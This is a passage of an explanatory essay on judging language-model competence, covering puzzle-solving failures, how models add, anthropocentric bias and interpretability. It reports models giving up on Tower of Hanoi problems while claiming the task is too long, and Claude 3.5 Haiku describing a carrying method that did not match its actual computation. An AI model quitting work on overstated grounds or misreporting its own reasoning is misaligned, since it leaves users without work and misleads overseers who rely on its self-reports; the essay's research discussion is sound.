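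Later experiments tried to separate the possible causes. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still failed at around eight disks. This is strong evidence that answer length was not the whole explanation, though errors could still accumulate from one request to the next. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the same model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leave few valid solutions. The original scores combined failures on impossible items with failures on difficult ones, which made them look like a general inability.

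*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. The system gave each move to a separate run of a model, collected several answers and accepted one only when it led by enough votes. It also discarded answers that showed signs of error. Language models can evidently supply the individual moves, but the system relied on software to divide the task and catch errors, so its success does not show that one model could solve the puzzle unaided.

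In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested Lawsen's idea that models give up too early. They ran six models on 270 Tower of Hanoi problems and used a panel of language models to sort the failures into those where the model stopped and wrote that the task was too long for it, and those where it tried and got the answer wrong.

| Model | Failures in which it gave up |
|---|---|
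| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The two models at the top are those Shojaee and colleagues had studied most closely, so Lawsen was partly right about them. For the other four, most failures were wrong attempts. A model that gives up might also have failed if it had continued. Igbinedion and colleagues addressed this by training a model on correct solutions in which no model had complained about length. It gave up less than half as often, and it became more accurate than a model trained on all the correct solutions. They think models give up because they overestimate the tokens required, but they asked for these estimates only after the model had finished, so the estimates may be a result of giving up instead of its cause.

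Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, avoided the problem of accumulating errors. The models had to reconstruct a logical formula term by term, but at each step they were given the correct earlier terms. Accuracy on the next term still collapsed as the formula grew, even in frontier models, but not when the models could write and run code. Each new term requires the model to cancel out the effects of all the earlier ones, so the work within each step grows with the formula. The models could specify the right computation but could not carry it out reliably in their own text.

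Shojaee and colleagues therefore found that models have a real weakness in carrying out long procedures exactly. Later experiments confirmed it after removing the impossible items and giving the models enough room to answer. But the broader conclusion that Shojaee and colleagues drew about problem-solving does not follow, because a model can know a method and still fail to execute it hundreds of times in a row.

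### Telling an obstacle from an excuse

An appeal to an auxiliary factor is testable if it predicts which failures should disappear when the factor is removed. The claim that a model has an ability but something interfered predicts nothing until someone specifies what interfered. Lawsen's first calculation was testable because it predicted a limit at six or seven disks from an assumption that others could check, though that assumption turned out to be false.

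A test that removes the obstacle must also not give away the answer. In the invented example, a system that failed with the obstacle present had a 39% chance of being competent. Suppose it then takes a separate test without the obstacle, which 95% of competent systems and 5% of incompetent ones pass. If it passes, the chance rises to 92%. If it fails, the chance drops to 3%, so the obstacle no longer does much to excuse the first failure. But if the new test helps so much that half of the incompetent systems pass too, passing raises the chance only to 55%. The letter-string results with code execution are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many systems without analogical ability would have passed with the same help.

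Models sometimes fail even when there is no obstacle that a tester could remove. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Independent errors would produce much of this gap, since four answers that are each 97% reliable are all correct only 89% of the time. Each of these five models could answer at least one question correctly in every family, which suggests scattered slips more than completely missing abilities.

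Whether such slips count as a lack of competence depends on the standard of success. Someone who makes one mistake in 30 sums can add, but may not be competent to run a payroll without checks. Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence leaves the standard open, so a tester can include reliability in it. Frequent unexplained errors then count directly against the model. If the tester only wants to know whether the model has a general method, a few errors among many varied successes count for little. Testers should say which standard they are using before they see the scores.

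The choice matters most when a developer uses a failed test to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks. Reliability is the wrong standard here, because an attacker can try repeatedly, supply tools and let the model reason for hours. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. A failed test is good evidence of safety only if the testers gave the model as much help and as many attempts as an attacker could.

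## Type-II bias: when a non-human method counts as competence

In Millière and Rathkopf's full definition, Type-II bias is the assumption that any substantive difference between a model's strategy and the human one shows that the model's solution lacks generality, even if the model does as well as the average person or better. They summarize this biased view with the slogan that all cognitive kinds are human ones.

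In the workshop version, Millière and Rathkopf compare two imaginary models. One looks up its answers in a giant table of memorised sums. It would pass any test made up of the table's entries, but it is not competent at addition, because it cannot answer a sum that is missing from the table. The other has learned a general algorithm for addition that differs from ours, and it is competent. The method matters to Millière and Rathkopf because it helps predict what a model would do with sums that nobody has tried.

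### How language models add

Real models fall somewhere between these two. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with an approximation that is easier to interpret, followed which components influenced the answer, and altered some of them to check their effect. They found two parallel paths that together produce 95. One estimates the sum from the rough sizes of the two numbers. The other uses only the last digits, and includes a component that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 by promoting answers ending in 5.

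Children learn to add column by column and carry the one. Haiku's method is different, but it can be exact. Only one of any ten consecutive whole numbers ends in 5, so if the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 means the answer must be 95. The last-digit path is a small lookup table, but people also memorise that 6 and 9 make 15 and use that in longer sums. The estimate is the weaker part because it has to be accurate to within a range of ten however large the numbers are, while column addition only repeats the same easy step.

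The component for 6 and 9 was also active outside explicit sums, such as when the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. This suggests the model had learned something more general than the answers to exercises. But when asked how it had added the numbers, the model described carrying the one, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. A tester who trusted this explanation would have thought the model added the way people do.

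Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models that had to answer problems such as "226 − 68 =" immediately. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to account for most of its correct answers. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others when the first number is even. Many of them directly raise the scores of answers that fit:

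score(r) = Σ aₙ(x, y) × vₙ(r)

Here aₙ(x, y) is how active neuron n is when the model is given the numbers x and y, and vₙ(r) is how strongly that neuron promotes the answer r. No single neuron computes the result, but the neurons' combined support is usually greatest for the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorisation and a robust algorithm.

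They tested this by switching off all the neurons that followed one type of pattern. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The problems that the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less.

The two studies are more compatible than they seem, because a neuron for results between 150 and 180 supplies a rough estimate, and a neuron for even numbers carries information about the last digit. Whether such methods are general enough for Millière and Rathkopf depends on the range of numbers. There are about half a million additions with results up to 1,000, and Nikankin and colleagues identified only 3,200 important neurons for addition, so the model cannot have a separate neuron for each sum. But the model makes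 mistakes even in this range, and the study gives no reason to expect the same heuristics to work for ten-digit numbers. The trigonometric circuit for modular addition is a better example of a general non-human algorithm, because it works for every pair of numbers in its range.

The models in the study also treat a number such as 226 as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models reading one digit at a time may work differently. A current model can write out a long addition in steps or run code, so its method for answering immediately is weak evidence of whether it can add.

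### Two claims in one definition

The definition of Type-II bias combines two claims about non-human methods. The first is that they are less general, which testers can check by giving the model new problems. The second is that they are not genuine competence. No score could refute the second claim, because it is about the concept of competence and a critic could make it even about a model that never makes a mistake.

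The claim about generality is sometimes right, as the bag of heuristics shows. A difference in method can also be legitimate evidence. Column addition works for numbers of any length, so finding it inside a model would make us more confident that the model could handle long numbers. Finding that the model does not use it must then, by the rules of probability, make us at least slightly less confident. But it is a mistake to judge the model on that evidence alone, without examining the method it does use or testing that method on longer numbers.

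The conceptual claim that a competence requires the human method has to be argued for each particular competence. Someone who tests mental arithmetic can reasonably reject an answer from a calculator, and someone who tests analogical reasoning may object to a model that solves letter puzzles by running code. It is harder to see why addition in general should require the human method. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard of success, which leaves out the method. Their definition does not refute a critic who wants to include the method, but the critic should explain what the extra requirement is for.

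Millière and Rathkopf distinguish Type-II bias from "anthropofabulation", a term Buckner introduced in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013). By their account, anthropofabulation means defining psychological terms such as "episodic memory" so that they require human sophistication, and exaggerating how consistent and reflective people usually are. Type-II bias does not exaggerate human performance, and it concerns the process rather than the meaning of a word. The second difference is less clear than the first, because a critic who insists that only the human process is "genuine" addition is in effect defining addition in human terms.

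The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues merges the two ideas. It says that anthropocentric bias, as Millière and Rathkopf use the term, includes both dismissing an ability because the model achieves it in an unfamiliar way and "holding models to standards that humans would not meet either". The second is much closer to anthropofabulation. The distinction is worth keeping because the remedies differ. Giving people the same test can reveal an inflated standard, but it cannot show whether a model's unusual method is general.

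### Do language models have syntax?

Millière and Rathkopf see Type-II bias in the debate about syntax. They write that many linguists in Chomsky's generative tradition would deny that language models have genuine syntactic competence, on the grounds that the models are statistical systems that learned to predict the next word and lack internal knowledge of hierarchical rules. Millière and Rathkopf object that this makes models incompetent "by fiat", regardless of what they can do. Two of the three works they cite for the linguists' view, from 1965 and 2015, predate large language models.

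Katzir (2023) makes a more detailed version of the linguists' case in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, a reply to Steven Piantadosi's proposal that models such as GPT-3 are better theories of human language than those of generative linguistics. One of Katzir's examples is a rule that the linguist John Ross described in 1967. English allows "the man that Mary met and that John called", but not "the man that Mary met and that John called his sister". If one half of the phrase has a gap where "the man" would go, the other half needs one too. Katzir writes that every English-speaking child grasps this, but GPT-4 preferred the wrong sentence in a similar pair, and four other models failed on the rule in an earlier study.

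Katzir adds that his conclusion would stand even if a future model learned the rule from more data, because he is concerned with what a learner picks up from the amount of language a child hears. He also points out that many languages have this rule and no known language has the opposite one. Generative linguists explain such patterns by innate biases, and he sees nothing in language models that would produce the patterns.

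This argument does not commit Type-II bias. Katzir asks whether models explain how people learn and use language, and differences between models and people bear directly on that question. He compares Piantadosi's claim to discovering that a new drone has accidentally solved a problem about how birds fly, but a drone can fly without solving that problem. Katzir also accepts that GPT-4's competence seems to support the correct analysis of centre-embedded sentences, which someone who denied all non-human competence could not accept.

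His claims about what models can do are weaker. He argues that a model's mistakes always reflect its competence, because extra time doesn't help it as it helps people. His evidence is that GPT-3.5 repeated its answer about a centre-embedded sentence when he asked it to think longer. But that request did not make it write out an analysis first, so it had little extra processing. He also argues that models cannot distinguish what is likely from what is grammatical. After "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday", GPT-4 chose "are" over "destroys", although the subject, "duck", is singular. But he asked GPT-4 directly, which brings the usual problems with such questions, and Li and Kim later found a representation of grammaticality that plausibility could not fully explain.

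Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* disputes the view that models lack hierarchical syntax, offering evidence that they learn to represent it, though perhaps through different computations from those in linguists' theories. Hewitt and Manning reported early evidence of this kind in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019). They looked for a simple transformation of a model's activations that would turn the distance between two words into the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", for example, "keys" is one step from "rust" and "cabinet" is two, although "cabinet" is right next to "rust". They found such a transformation for the language model BERT.

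This is evidence against the claim that models track only which words tend to occur together. It does not answer Katzir, because a model could represent the tree and still need far more data than a child. Millière and Rathkopf's charge applies only to linguists who say that syntactic competence requires the human architecture and then draw conclusions about what models can do.

### Human-like errors and valid tests

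Other researchers use human behaviour to decide whether a test is valid. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam made for people is a fair test of a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways that people do. We can test people with a few questions because we know which of their mistakes occur together. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model that correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme but misapplies it in ways that nobody who could give that explanation would.

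Mancoridis and colleagues do not commit Type-II bias, because they object to models' failures, not to an unusual way of succeeding. Their argument supports Millière and Rathkopf's view that psychological tests rest on assumptions about people that may not hold for models. It could still involve Type-I bias. A model reads tokens instead of hearing sounds, so it may fail to write a rhyme for reasons that have little to do with understanding the rhyme scheme. That would not explain a failure to apply a concept that does not depend on sound.

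ConceptARC is a harder case. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of one grid of coloured squares changing into another, then applies the same rule to a new grid. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger and colleagues also asked solvers to state the rule in words. When models received the grids as text, some matched human accuracy, but their rules often relied on superficial features and captured the intended idea less often than people's rules did. When models received images, their accuracy fell sharply, although many of their rules were right. They concluded that judging models by accuracy alone can overrate them on text and underrate them on images.

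Marking down a correct answer because the model used an unintended rule could be Type-II bias. Suppose a puzzle's intended rule is to keep the largest object, but a model keeps the colour that covers the most squares. Both rules may fit every example. The model's rule is a shortcut if the puzzle is about objects, but this matters only when the two rules give different answers, as they can on a grid where one colour appears in many small objects. A tester can create such a grid and see which answer the model gives. If the model's rule keeps working on grids like these, rejecting it as unintended is a bias, unless the test is meant to measure resemblance to people. Beger and colleagues ask whether the reasoning is human-like, so their comparison is legitimate for that question. A model's stated rule may also differ from the one it used, since Haiku's account of how it added two numbers did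 not match its computation.

### Humans as the yardstick

Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human cognition is the right standard because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and because models learn from what people write. They agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these abilities as what the philosopher Ali Boyle calls "investigative kinds". Researchers can use them to decide what to look for without requiring every thinking system to match them.

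As van Duijn and colleagues describe it, Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. They could recover the position of the pieces from the network's activations, and when they edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. They needed a complex decoding method, though, which might have computed the positions itself instead of reading them from the network. Nanda and colleagues later found that a simple method worked if they labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The human labels were a useful start, but researchers who insisted on them would have missed how the network represented the game.

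The other part of the reply draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels for describing a system. The computational level is what the system computes, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementational level is its physical machinery. If the definition of a competence included having a brain, no experiment could show that a computer had that competence. Millière and Rathkopf therefore leave physical machinery out of their definitions and study the other two levels.

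This argument answers critics who require a biological brain, but not most of those whom Millière and Rathkopf accuse of Type-II bias. A linguist who says that syntax requires a particular way of building sentences is making a claim about the algorithm. Marr's levels allow syntax to be defined by its algorithm, so rejecting that definition requires a separate argument that other algorithms can perform the same function.

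More broadly, Millière and Rathkopf propose revising concepts and knowledge of mechanisms together. Researchers start with a human ability, find out how a model does something similar, and adjust their description of the ability, which changes what they look for next. This may produce new categories designed for machines. The danger is that researchers will redefine an ability until the model has it. In the workshop version, they say the aim is to find the most predictive and explanatory match between tasks, abilities and mechanisms, which offers some protection against this. If Haiku adds by combining an estimate with a last digit, a poor estimate should make it miss by exactly ten, in either direction. People who forget to carry in a two-digit sum also miss by ten, but their answer is always too low. If the model's mistakes did not fit this pattern, researchers would have to revise the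 description.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers often judge whether a non-human method is general by what they find inside the model, and they can be wrong about that. Millière and Rathkopf called interpretability "essential" against Type-I bias in the workshop version and useful in the journal version. In both, they describe its role against Type-II bias as "more nuanced", because researchers may find a human-looking feature that contributes little to what the model does.

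Makelov and colleagues, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), found that even changing the activations can mislead researchers. A common experiment copies part of a model's activity from one run into another. If the answer changes as expected, researchers conclude that this part carries the relevant information. But it may combine two components, one that reflects the information but has no effect on the answer, and another that can affect the answer but is normally inactive. Copying them then activates a path that the model does not ordinarily use. Human categories can also distort the results. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted neurons into types people can recognise, and that the model's own abstractions may differ.

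Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers should start from how a model behaves across many situations. Their main example is belief. A barrister may accept for a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. Similarly, a researcher who finds that a model represents a statement as true cannot tell from this alone whether the model believes the statement or only accepts it. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the practical stakes and the evidence, because acceptance varies with the stakes and belief should respond to evidence. Friedman and Duede recommend "severe" tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability being tested.

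They discuss beliefs, desires and intentions, which are harder to define than success at addition. A severe test of addition could use long numbers that are very unlikely to appear in the training data. Consistent success would rule out a table of memorised sums without looking inside the model. Interpretability is more useful for choosing such a test, since a tester who knows that a method depends on a rough estimate can work out where it is likely to fail.

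Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, attributes to some sceptics the rule that behaviour is evidence of a cognitive ability only if there is a theoretical reason to think the system could have it. Bender and Koller would require a connection between words and things in the world, and Gary Marcus would require the right kind of symbolic representation. The rule is meant to prevent anthropomorphism, but it resembles Type-II bias because it discounts success in a system that lacks a favoured feature.

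Rushing shows that the rule has an absurd consequence. Here is an invented example, with the chance that a system understands language:

| | Has the feature | Lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 90% | 30% |
| Fails the test | 60% | 10% |

Passing is good evidence of understanding in both columns. But the rule says that if we don't know whether a system has the feature, its result should make no difference. Suppose the overall chance of understanding is 40% whether a system passes or fails. Then 17% of the systems that pass must have the feature, because 0.17 × 90% + 0.83 × 30% is about 40%, and 60% of those that fail must have it, because 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%. Failing would therefore make it more likely that a system has the feature. Rushing points out that, under this rule, a rubbish bin's failure to answer our questions should make us more confident that it connects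 words to the world.

Rushing thinks that a weaker rule, under which behaviour is very slight evidence of understanding, usually leads to the same trouble. But a sceptic can avoid it by holding that the feature is rare and that success means little without it. Suppose 2% of the systems that pass have the feature, compared with 1% of those that fail. Among systems with the feature, the chance of understanding is 30% after a failure and 90% after a success. Among systems without it, the chance is 1% after a failure and 2% after a success. Overall, the chance is then about 1% after a failure and 4% after a success. Success is therefore slight evidence of understanding, and it also makes the feature more likely, as it should.

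Rushing's argument therefore defeats the strict rule but not every form of scepticism about behaviour. The cautious sceptic still has to defend the assumption that understanding is so rare in systems without the feature. Rushing recommends treating unexpected behaviour as evidence about theories of cognition as well as about the system. If systems without the feature keep passing tests that were supposed to require it, the sceptic should become less confident that the feature is necessary.
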